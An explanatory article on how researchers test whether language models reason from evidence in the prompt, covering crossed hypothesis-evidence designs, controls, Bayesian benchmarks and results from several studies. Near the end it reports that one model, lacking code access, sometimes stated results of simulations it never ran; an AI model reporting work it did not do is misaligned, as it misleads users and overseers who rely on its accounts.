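# Whether language models reason from stated evidence: tests that cross hypotheses with supporting and opposing evidence

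## How a test crosses hypotheses with supporting and opposing evidence

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The text given to the model is the prompt, and the model's continuation is the answer. During training, a model also learns many facts about the world, such as that penguins are birds, fuses blow, and cats eat fish. This parametric knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can use it even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

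Prompts usually include information, such as a patient's test results that a doctor pastes in or web page text that a search tool adds. This information is stated evidence if it bears on whether a claim, called the hypothesis, is true. Stated evidence that makes the hypothesis less likely is counter-evidence.

Suppose a doctor gives a model a lab report from January that shows influenza and asks whether the patient has influenza. The model correctly answers yes. It may have used the report, or it may have relied on having learned in training that feverish patients in January quite often have influenza. In the second case, it would have answered yes even if the report had shown something else. A model's prior belief is what it answers about a hypothesis before it gets the evidence; the term describes the model's output and implies nothing about an inner life. If the evidence always agrees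 with the model's prior belief, we can't tell from its right answers, however many there are, whether it used the evidence.

A crossed test presents every hypothesis twice, once with supporting evidence and once with opposing evidence, in versions that are otherwise as similar as possible. Some of the hypotheses are claims that a model would accept without any evidence, and others are claims that it would reject.

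### The four cells

In one example, the prompt describes a house losing power one evening, adds one sentence from the electrician who came to look, and asks whether a given explanation is true. The test uses two explanations and pairs each with either supporting or opposing evidence, which makes four cells.

| | Supporting evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible hypothesis: a fuse blew | The electrician found the fuse burnt through. | The electrician found the fuse intact. |
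| Implausible hypothesis: a squirrel gnawed through a cable | The electrician found fresh tooth marks on the cable. | The electrician found the cable unmarked. |

The tester counts "yes" as right in the left column and "no" in the right column. With the burnt fuse and the unmarked cable, the evidence agrees with what most people would guess without it. A model that answered without using the electrician's sentence would still get both right. It would get the intact fuse and the gnawed cable wrong, so the tester learns most from those two cells.

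Psychologists used this layout on people long before language models existed, usually with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave such arguments to 14 models. For example, "All mammals walk" and "Whales are mammals" together imply that whales walk, which is false. "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water" don't imply that roses are flowers, even though it's true. The model has to judge only whether the conclusion follows. Validity therefore corresponds to the direction of the evidence in the power-cut table, and the believability of the conclusion corresponds to plausibility. The cells work in the same way, but the fit is not exact, since an invalid argument merely fails to establish its conclusion, while counter-evidence tells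 against it.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, reported accuracy for each combination of valid or invalid argument and true or false conclusion. They built 1,280 syllogisms from related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines, and asked open models whether each argument was valid. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out any reasoning, it was right on all the valid arguments with true conclusions and 98% of the invalid ones with false conclusions. Its accuracy fell to 61% on valid arguments with false conclusions and 67.5% on invalid ones with true conclusions. Harder logic cannot explain the drop, because the set covers the same 64 types of argument under both kinds of conclusion. A test using only the combinations where logic and common knowledge agree would have shown nearly perfect accuracy.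 When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy rose to 93% on valid arguments with false conclusions and 87% on invalid ones with true conclusions.

### Two models with nearly the same score

The made-up numbers below illustrate the arithmetic. Each is the share of prompts on which one of two imaginary models endorses the hypothesis.

| Share of "yes" answers (illustrative) | Model A | Model B |
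|---|---|---|
| Plausible hypothesis, supporting evidence | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Plausible hypothesis, counter-evidence | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Implausible hypothesis, supporting evidence | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Implausible hypothesis, counter-evidence | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The evidence effect is how much a model's answers change when opposing evidence replaces supporting evidence and nothing else changes. For Model A it is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 for both hypotheses. For Model B it is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07 for the plausible hypothesis and 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 for the implausible one, an average of 0.075. The electrician's sentence therefore affects Model A's answers ten times as much as Model B's.

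The hypothesis effect is the change in a model's answer when the hypothesis changes but the direction of the evidence stays the same. Model A shows no hypothesis effect. Model B's answer falls from 0.92 to 0.20 when the evidence supports the hypothesis, a difference of 0.72, and from 0.85 to 0.12 when the evidence opposes it, a difference of 0.73, so the average effect is 0.725. Knowing which explanation the prompt mentions is enough to predict Model B's answer.

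If a tester uses only two of the cells, the plausible hypothesis with support and the implausible one with counter-evidence, Model B scores higher than Model A even though it hardly uses the evidence. Model B's accuracy is 0.92 in the first cell and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 in the second, for an average of 0.90. Model A's accuracy is 0.90 and 0.85, for an average of 0.875. A tester can easily choose only these two cells by accident, because true claims mostly come with evidence for them and false claims with evidence against them.

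With all four cells, B's shares of right answers are 0.92, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.88, and its score falls to about 0.54, a little better than a coin toss. A's score stays at 0.875.

There is some simple algebra behind this. Where all four cells count equally:

- score on all four cells = ½ + ½ × (evidence effect)
- score on the cells where prior and evidence agree = ½ + ½ × (evidence effect + hypothesis effect)
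- score on the cells where they conflict = ½ + ½ × (evidence effect − hypothesis effect)

A test that uses only the agreeing cells adds the two effects together, so it cannot show which one produced the score. In a test that uses only the conflicting cells, the two effects work against each other. Model B would score 0.175 on that test, and a reader might conclude that it interprets evidence backwards, even though the evidence moves it slightly in the right direction every time.

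Subtracting the third line from the second gives the hypothesis effect. Published studies mostly report this gap, under other names. Bertolazzi and colleagues call it the content effect, and for Qwen2.5-32B they found it was 0.348 when the model answered directly and 0.096 when it reasoned first. Their cell accuracies also give the counterpart of the evidence effect, about 0.63 without written reasoning and 0.89 with it. So validity influenced this model more than plausibility did even without written reasoning, though plausibility interfered. Both this model and Model B could be described as biased, but the bias here is much milder.

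Poddar and colleagues found a mean gap of 10.8 percentage points across their 14 models, with gaps below 2 points for the best models and 46.9 points for the worst. The figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the study includes versions of each argument with made-up words, whose conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable, and the totals show that these were counted with the unbelievable ones. This blurs the contrast between believable and unbelievable conclusions that the gap should measure. Second, a model that gets nearly everything right has little room for a large gap. At 99% accuracy, with two halves of equal size, the gap cannot exceed 2 points. High accuracy on a full crossing is a good result, but the small gap that comes with it is not a separate finding.

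### Where the matched evidence comes from

The practice of writing evidence in opposed pairs grew out of work on defeasible inference, which means drawing conclusions that are reasonable given present information but that we may have to withdraw when we learn more. For example, we can infer that Tweety flies from the fact that Tweety is a bird, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians and early AI researchers studied such cases in formal notation for decades. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) turned them into a test in ordinary English. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) credits this test as the first natural-language dataset for defeasible reasoning.

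Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an update. The premise describes a situation, such as a man sitting in a dim restaurant. The hypothesis is something the premise neither proves nor rules out, such as that he is eating. The update adds a fact, such as that he is browsing a menu. An update that makes the hypothesis less likely is called a weakener, and one that makes it more likely is called a strengthener. Rudinger and her co-authors took situations from three existing collections, on image captions, everyday causes and effects, and social norms. Crowdworkers then wrote both kinds of update.

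The crowdworkers were not allowed to contradict the premise in an update. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a later study that uses the same data, gives the example of a group of people around a rectangular table. The natural guess that they are having a work meeting becomes less plausible once we learn that the people are toddlers. The premise is still true, so a program that only looks for contradictions between sentences would find none. To get the item right, it would also need information about toddlers and meetings.

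Rudinger and colleagues asked models to label an update as a strengthener or a weakener, and to write updates of a specified type. The models of 2020 succeeded at the writing task up to 68% of the time, well behind people. Later datasets applied this approach to other kinds of material. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) pairs claims about cause and effect with "supporters" and "defeaters", and requires any measure of causal strength to rise with supporters and fall with defeaters. *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) replaces the written premise with a video clip.

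A dataset of this sort is still not a crossed test, because it varies the direction of the evidence but does not sort the hypotheses into plausible and implausible ones. Crossed tests take that sorting from psychologists' work on syllogisms. The model's task also differs, since it labels the direction of an update instead of judging the hypothesis in light of that update. A model could correctly label the menu as a weakener and still answer that the man is eating, so good results on labelling do not show that it can judge hypotheses.

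Other tests have a model choose among several explanations or write one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason towards explanations, places the dataset of Rudinger and her co-authors among those that evaluate a single candidate. Using a single candidate makes the effect of evidence easier to measure. When a model must choose between the fuse and the squirrel, evidence against the fuse also favours the squirrel, so a changed answer could come from a new assessment of either explanation.

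### What the controls rule out

Even a test that fully crosses hypotheses with evidence can mislead if the wording of the evidence reveals the answer. People tend to word weakeners in a certain way. A model given only the updates from the 2020 dataset, without the premises or hypotheses, labelled them about 15 points better than a model that always chose the more common label.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, asked what can be concluded from such a result. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the 2020 dataset and tested it on the part that comes from image captions. It was right 65% of the time when given only the update and 82% when given the full input. They then took items that a model could solve by a shortcut and edited the context so that the right label flipped. In one item, the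 update is that blackout curtains cover the windows, which weakens the hypothesis that a concert is taking place at night. In the edited version, the hypothesis is that the concert is taking place in the daytime, and the same update strengthens it. Because the update is worded identically in both versions, a model can't determine the right label from the update alone.

RoBERTa got about 75% of these edited items right. On a companion set, made from ordinary inference questions, it scored between 76% and 90% on five of six kinds of edit, but only 42% on the sixth, in which the edit made a previously neutral hypothesis follow from the premise. RoBERTa had clearly learned to use the context, if unevenly, even though it could have ignored it.

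Their argument applies to ablation in general, which means removing the evidence to see whether the answer changes. If the model still gives the right answer without the electrician's sentence, it did not need that sentence, but it may still have used it. Similarly, a person who already suspects the fuse may still read the report, and would change their mind if it contradicted that suspicion. To find out whether the model used the evidence, the tester has to replace it with something that contradicts it.

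Writing the opposing version of the evidence by hand is slow, and hand-written versions differ in more than which side they support. For questions with a short factual answer, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) instead replaces the answer in the evidence with a different real entity of exactly the same type, such as another city for a city or another year for a year, so the two versions differ in little else. A language model picks the replacement after receiving the question and its answer. As a check, a model then answers from each version of the passages, with an instruction to rely on them even where they contradict its prior knowledge. Because such evidence states the answer outright, it can show whether a model reads what it is given, but it is much less useful for testing whether the model can weigh evidence that only makes a claim less likely.

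A prompt with no evidence can also be used to measure the model's prior belief, which may differ from the tester's idea of what is plausible. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, compared how likely a model found two endings, "fish" and "cabbages", for sentences such as "Families would feed cats with". With no context, GPT-3 preferred the unrealistic ending in 14.7% of a large set of such items. They also used conditional prompts, which ask for a judgement given a stated supposition or stated evidence. With a context that began, for example, "If cats were vegetarians", the figure rose to 71.3%. The 14.7% baseline is needed to work out how much of the 71.3% was due to the supposition.

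The same study shows how a model can change its answer for a poor reason. "Vegetarians" and "cabbages" often appear together in text, so the word "vegetarians" alone might make "cabbages" more likely. In another version of the test, the next sentence begins "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer again. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell back to 28%. RoBERTa's fell only from 61.4% to 57.3%, which suggests that the older model had been responding almost entirely to the nearby word. These models all date from 2022 or earlier, and their scores are out of date. The confound remains, though, because supporting evidence nearly always shares vocabulary with the hypothesis it supports.

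Irrelevant evidence should not change a model's answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two 2024 OpenAI models science questions with no passage, with the right passage, or with a passage that belonged to another question. GPT-3.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly without a passage, 84% with the right one and 53% with the stray one. GPT-4o went from 73% without a passage to 70% with the stray one, a difference of six answers out of 200 that could be noise. When the stray text came from a very different field, such as arithmetic problems, both models' results moved back towards their no-passage levels. A tester who uses irrelevant evidence as a control therefore has to decide how irrelevant it should be. Because any extra text may distract a model a little, comparing "evidence" with "no evidence" also mixes that distraction with the effect of what the evidence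 says. Supporting evidence and counter-evidence of the same length distract about equally, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of the distraction effect.

Some new information is relevant and still gives no reason to change one's mind. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a dataset in which a model first draws a simple conclusion: a student who has an essay to finish will study late in the library, and she does have an essay to finish. In some items the next premise is that she will study late if the library stays open, and most people then retreat to "she may or may not". In others it is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, which leaves the conclusion alone. The authors tried about 30 models. Those that were good at revising were often poor at holding still. A test with only the library items would have rewarded a model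 that backs down whenever anything new turns up. (The answer key follows the majority of human readers here. By strict logic she studies late in both cases.)

The last control removes the prior belief. If a claim concerns "blargs" and "zimons", as in Poddar and colleagues' made-up versions, a model has nothing to recall about it. Sadhu and colleagues also use invented names throughout. Li and colleagues made a milder change, replacing "cats" with "pets", because little is known about what pets in general eat. These tests measure fairly cleanly whether a model can use evidence at all. Testing whether it will use evidence that contradicts something it learned in training requires claims about real things, such as squirrels and fuses.

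### How far an answer should move

It is easy to confuse whether a model's answer changes when the evidence changes, whether it changes in the right direction, and whether it changes by the right amount. The size of the evidence effect shows whether the answer changes, and its sign shows whether the direction is right. Judging the amount requires a standard, usually Bayes' rule.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, evidence multiplies the odds by a single number:

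odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The evidence supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, is counter-evidence if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

In the squirrel example, again with invented numbers, the chance that a squirrel caused the power cut is 5% before the electrician reports, or odds of 1 to 19. If a squirrel did it, the electrician will find fresh tooth marks with probability 0.90. If something else did, the probability is 0.05, since squirrels can chew on things without cutting the power. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Finding tooth marks therefore raises the odds to 18 to 19, a probability of about 0.49.

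The strong evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 5% to almost half. Because the hypothesis started out so unlikely, a careful reasoner who has to answer yes or no would still narrowly answer no. A tester whose key has "yes" in that cell would record a failure to follow the evidence, even though the reasoning was sound.

One can fill in all four cells for such a reasoner by starting the fuse hypothesis at 60%, keeping the likelihood ratio of the supporting evidence at 18, and giving the counter-evidence the ratio that the same assumptions imply, 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105.

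| Probability after the evidence (illustrative) | Supporting evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse, 0.60 before | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Squirrel, 0.05 before | 0.49 | 0.006 |

This reasoner has a hypothesis effect of about 0.30, so whether such an effect is a fault depends on the prompt. If the instruction was to judge by the electrician's sentence alone, the effect should be near zero and Model A is the better model. If the question was what probably happened, a model that treats squirrels and fuses exactly alike ignores useful knowledge.

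Testers can limit the influence of a model's prior beliefs in two ways, and both have drawbacks. They can make the evidence decisive enough to outweigh any reasonable prior, but then the test mostly measures reading comprehension. Or they can instruct the model to set aside what it knows, though a model that ignores the instruction will then fail for a reason that has little to do with how it uses evidence.

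Odds also make it easier to compare effects that start from different levels, which is hard to do with differences between proportions. Poddar and colleagues take this concern from critics of the older research on people. A rise from 0.50 to 0.58 and a rise from 0.91 to 0.99 are both 8 points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and the second by about 10. In the table above, changing from counter-evidence to support multiplies the odds by 171 for both the fuse and the squirrel. The evidence effect in proportions is 0.83 for the fuse and 0.48 for the squirrel, which could be mistaken for a bias against the squirrel explanation. The same change multiplies Model A's odds by 51 for either hypothesis, and Model B's by only about 2.0 and 1.8. Model B therefore responds weakly to evidence whichever explanation is in the prompt. Its differences of 0.07 and 0.08 wouldn't be enough to show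 this, since probabilities already near 0 or 1 could also have kept them small.

The share of "yes" answers is only a rough measure of confidence, which limits this method. If a model always gives its most likely answer, the share jumps from 0 to 1 when its confidence passes one half and doesn't change anywhere else. Some testers therefore ask the model how confident it is. Kim and colleagues did this and compared the stated confidence with the rule's predictions. They could not check exactly how much confidence should change, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of an ordinary paragraph, so they checked the order of the effects. Evidence from a reputable source should raise confidence more than an anonymous post does, and it did when the models stated their confidence in words. Accuracy did not always rise with confidence. When the evidence differed in source or level of detail, the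 weaker evidence sometimes came with more correct answers.

The confidence score is for whatever answer the model has just given. If a conflicting passage changes that answer, the scores before and after refer to different hypotheses, so comparing them reveals little about how much the model's belief in either one changed. A crossed test avoids this problem by stating the same hypothesis in the prompt each time.

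### Four readings of the results

Researchers who have run these tests disagree about what they found. Some conclude that models follow the evidence in the prompt, even for implausible hypotheses, and change their answers when it changes. Others, including Sadhu and colleagues, conclude that models readily accept evidence that agrees with their earlier answers and resist evidence that contradicts them. A third view is that models accept evidence too easily, without weighing how strong, relevant or trustworthy it is. Still others attribute many of the recorded failures to the test, because the scoring was wrong or the model interpreted the question in a reasonable way that the tester had not intended.

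## The case that models follow the evidence they are given

On this view, a model changes its answer when the evidence in the prompt changes, even if it learned something different in training. Some researchers also argue that the model's confidence changes by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Models change their answers very reliably when the prompt states the new answer outright, and fairly reliably when the prompt only hints at it. It is much less clear whether their confidence changes by the right amount.

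### Reversing the results of 250 cancer trials

The best support from real documents comes from *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026), published in JMIR AI. Windisch and his co-authors used 250 randomised trials of cancer treatments that seven major medical journals published between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups of patients and had a single primary end point, the outcome investigators choose in advance to decide whether a trial has succeeded. Of these trials, 146 were positive, meaning they met their end point, and 104 were negative. The models had to classify each trial with one word, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE".

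The abstracts of these trials are public and many are probably in the models' training data, so a model could classify a trial correctly without using the abstract in the prompt. The team therefore gave each model five versions of every trial. One had the real title and abstract, one had only the title, and one had only the DOI, an identifier that reveals almost nothing about a paper's findings. For the other two, the team rewrote the abstract to report the opposite result, and included the DOI in only one of them.

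| Accuracy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed result with the real DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the right answer is the one in the rewritten text, which is the opposite of what the trial found. The team changed the sentences that reported the primary end point but did not change the descriptions of the background, patients and treatments. They had to edit the results and conclusions of all 250 abstracts but only 13 of the titles.

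A model could reach the accuracy of 0.96 to 0.97 seen on real abstracts by reading them or by having memorised the outcome of nearly every trial. The reversed abstracts separate these explanations, because a model that answered from perfect memory would get almost all of them wrong. A model that used only the title could score no higher than about 0.26 on them, since 237 titles stayed the same. The actual scores on the reversed abstracts were 0.96 to 0.99.

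These rows correspond to the cells of a crossed test where prior and evidence agree and the cells where they conflict. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 1 gives the evidence effect, which is 0.95 for GPT-5.2, 0.94 for Gemini and 0.93 for Claude. The difference between the two accuracies gives the influence of the trial's real outcome, which is at most 0.03 in either direction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored slightly higher on the reversed abstracts. The editing may have made some results clearer, since real abstracts don't always identify the primary end point.

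The rows with less text are harder to interpret. Some titles give away the result, which helps to explain why the models reached an accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 from titles alone. With the DOI alone, they scored 0.63 to 0.67, a little above the 0.584 they would have got by always answering "POSITIVE". They may have remembered some of the trials, or they may have used the journal and year that a DOI often contains. The low DOI scores weaken the main result somewhat, because if the models remembered few of the outcomes, the false abstract had little prior belief to overcome in most trials.

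Adding the real DOI back to the reversed abstract barely changed GPT-5.2's score and lowered Gemini's and Claude's by about one point each. The extra errors came mostly from failed trials that the rewritten abstracts described as successes. Gemini classified 92% of these as positive with the DOI and 96% without it, while Claude classified 90% as positive with it and 92% without. There were only 104 such trials, so the differences amount to about four trials for Gemini and two for Claude, which could easily be chance. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials as a further control. If a DOI from an unrelated trial lowered scores by the same amount, the cause would be the extra text and not a remembered result.

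The biggest limitation is that the abstracts state the result outright, so the task mostly measures reading comprehension. The task is useful for testing whether models can extract results from papers, but it doesn't require them to decide how much a small sample or a high dropout rate should count against a treatment.

### Well-known facts and indirect evidence

Following evidence is more impressive when the evidence contradicts facts the model has learned well. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this case with 450 short factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. He preceded each question with one confident sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. He also sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's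 Wikipedia page, a rough guide to how often the fact appears in training data. Even in the most popular third, the three models followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time.

The models could still use what they had learned. When Jeripity Venkata told them, for 100 of the questions, to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they gave the false answer only 6% to 12% of the time. So they seem to follow the supplied text by default, but a simple instruction can change that. Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the text less often when they had given their own answer earlier in the conversation. The plausibility of the text matters too. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models adopted the supplied answer in most cases on every dataset except the one made up of openly counterfactual claims.

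All of these tests state the answer in the prompt. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested whether models also respond to indirect evidence, using the strengtheners and weakeners that Rudinger and her co-authors had collected. He took 240 pairs of a situation and a hypothesis, each with one strengthener and one weakener. He asked models for the probability of the hypothesis, in per cent, given the situation alone, with the strengthener added, and with the weakener added. Each question was asked in a separate conversation so that a model could not simply adjust its earlier answer.

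He ran 15 set-ups of various models, some on all the pairs and others on half of them. In every set-up, the average answer moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. For example, strengtheners raised the answers of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol by 25.9 points and weakeners lowered them by 24.7. Replacing the strengthener with the weakener changed its answer by 50.6 points, an evidence effect of about 0.51. This effect is much smaller than in the cancer trials, as it should be, because these updates only make a hypothesis more or less likely.

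Of the individual updates, 83% moved gpt-6.1-sol's answers in the right direction, 9% moved them in the wrong direction, and the rest made no difference. Some of these apparent failures may be due to the data. When Jhang judged 20 other updates from the same dataset without seeing their labels, he agreed with 17 of the labels. Also, if a model already gives a hypothesis 100%, a strengthener can't raise it. The dataset records only the direction of each update, so the test can't show whether a movement of 25 points was too large or too small.

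### Checking a model against its own probabilities

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers changed as its own likelihoods implied. They took the likelihood ratios from the model because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of an ordinary sentence.

One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite author. The hypotheses are names such as Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, and the evidence is a remark about what the speaker likes to read. The researchers measured three things, each in a fresh copy of the model:

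- The prior is the probability that the model continues "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen".
- The likelihood is the probability that, after the text has named Jane Austen as the favourite, the model continues "I prefer reading" with "character-driven narratives".
- The posterior is the probability that the model continues "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" after the remark about character-driven narratives.

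They did the same for Dickens and compared the two authors. Working with pairs avoids having to list every author the speaker could have named. For hypotheses A and B and evidence E, the quantities are:

expected update = log [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

observed update = log [P(A given E) / P(B given E)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in the log odds. Under Bayes' rule the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over the whole dataset, so it is 1 if they always rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.

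Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 2 to 1 for Austen over Dickens and assigns the remark three times as much probability after Austen's name as after Dickens's. The odds should then rise to 6 to 1, an expected update of log 3, or about 1.10. If they rise only to 4 to 1, the observed update is log 2, or about 0.69. The model has then moved in the right direction, but only about 63% as far as its own likelihoods imply.

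Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model, using models from five families. Every model had a coefficient above zero. The smallest GPT-2 model, with about 0.14 billion parameters, scored 0.48, and a Qwen 2.5 model with almost 15 billion scored 0.74. Across all the models, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906, so bigger models' answers tended to agree more closely with their own likelihoods, at least in this size range. The study covers only models without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and all of them are much smaller than today's leading models.

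Even the most coherent models changed their probabilities too little in response to evidence. For the larger Qwen model, the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones was 0.48, where Bayes' rule requires 1. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 3 on average. The researchers don't know why. Random error in measuring the expected updates may explain part of the shortfall, because it would also flatten the slope.

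### Why an earlier version reached the opposite conclusion

In an earlier abstract with the same title, which is still on a co-author's website, Imran and colleagues reported that larger and more capable models were less coherent with Bayes' theorem. They had the same hypothesis but used a different measure, the Bayesian Coherence Error, which is the average squared difference between expected and observed updates. A lower error was supposed to mean better coherence.

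A model can get a low error on this measure by hardly responding to anything. For example, if a model gives every possible next word the same probability, all its likelihood ratios are 1, so its expected updates are zero. Its answers never change, so its observed updates are also zero. Its error is therefore zero, a perfect score, even though it has ignored all the evidence.

The same flaw penalises models whose probabilities differ more sharply from one hypothesis to another. A model that should move by 0.2 but moves by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, while a model that should move by 2 but moves by 1 has a squared error of 1, even though both moved half as far as they should have. Larger models tend to make more confident predictions, so they can look worse on this measure even if their updates follow the expected ones more closely. Imran and colleagues suspect that this problem also explains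 an earlier finding by other researchers that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5.

The new measure is better for this purpose, but it came after the old one had contradicted the hypothesis, so it would be good to repeat the result with a measure fixed in advance. A correlation also doesn't measure how far a model moves, so a model that always moved by exactly a tenth of the required amount would get a perfect coefficient. The slope does measure this, and it rose with model size in four of the five families for which the paper compares a small and a large model, but not in GPT-2.

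A bigger problem is that a model can be coherent and wrong. Suppose a model considers fresh tooth marks on a cable more likely if a fuse blew than if a squirrel gnawed through the cable. When the electrician reports tooth marks, the model becomes less confident that a squirrel caused the damage. This update follows Bayes' rule, so the model's coefficient would be excellent even though the likelihood it used is mistaken. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which applies the coefficient to games, describes it as a measure of self-consistency.

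In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to update their probabilities. Some came close to Bayes' rule, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that those probabilities were wrong, because a rule of thumb should not beat exact calculation from accurate probabilities so often. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports worse results for the updating itself. Models departed substantially from Bayes' rule, and their estimates were often better before they received extra information than after.

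### Coin flips, where the right answer is known

With coin flips, we can calculate the likelihoods ourselves instead of relying on the model for them. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models text such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probability of "heads" as the next word. Without any flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the percentage of flips that land on heads had little effect on models without chat training, which still gave heads a probability of around 60% to 80%. They responded much better to actual sequences of flips. Three flips improved their estimates considerably, although even 100 did not make them exact.

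Gupta and colleagues argue that most of the remaining error came from bad priors and not from bad updating. The standard formula shows how this could happen. If *a* and *b* describe the prior, as though the model had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, then:

estimated chance of heads = (*a* + heads seen) / (*a* + *b* + flips seen)

Suppose a coin lands heads in two of ten flips. A prior of *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, gives an estimate of 3/12, or 0.25. A prior of *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 gives 9/20, or 0.45. Both estimates follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the second is far from the observed 20% of heads because of its prior. A tester who didn't measure the prior might wrongly conclude that the second model gives the evidence too little weight.

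The models' answers fit the standard formula only approximately, however. In one experiment the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. To match the models' answers, the researchers had to add a discount factor, which reduces the weight of everything before each new flip. A factor of 1 leaves the weights unchanged. The best-fitting factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. At 0.91, all past flips together carry about the weight of 11 undiscounted flips, and at 0.31, about one and a half.

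Some discounting of earlier flips makes sense if the coin may change. But a model that relies almost entirely on the last flip or two is updating poorly, even if it moves in the right direction each time. The prior's influence also fades within a few flips, so a bad prior can't explain errors much later in the sequence. The argument about priors is therefore strongest for models with high discount factors and for the first few flips.

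Gupta and colleagues also found no benefit from size. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model seemed, if anything, worse at using the flips. Imran and colleagues found that coherence rose with size in the same family, but they used a different measure. Gupta and colleagues measured the distance from the correct probability, while the coherence coefficient measures whether updates rise and fall together.

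A later coin test suggests that both results could hold, because larger models can respond more strongly to evidence without getting closer to the right probability. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) the results of 100 flips, one at a time, from coins with different biases. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

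### When the prompt supplies the probabilities

Recent models can update by almost exactly the right amount when the prompt supplies all the information they need. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told the models how probable each class was to begin with, how a set of hidden attributes varied within each class, and how those attributes affected the results of each experiment. The models had to work out how probable each result was for each class. They did poorly when they had to answer immediately, but when they could reason first, their probabilities came very close to the correct ones. Google's Gemma-4-31B identified the right protein as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner did, and its occasional errors were in arithmetic.

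In a harder version, no simple formula gives the likelihoods, so the sensible approach is simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, it recognised that a simulation was needed but sometimes reported the output of simulations it had not run. With a Python environment, it wrote a suitable simulation and again matched the ideal reasoner. This is strong evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule, although the prompt gave exact probabilities linking the classes to their attributes and the attributes to the results.

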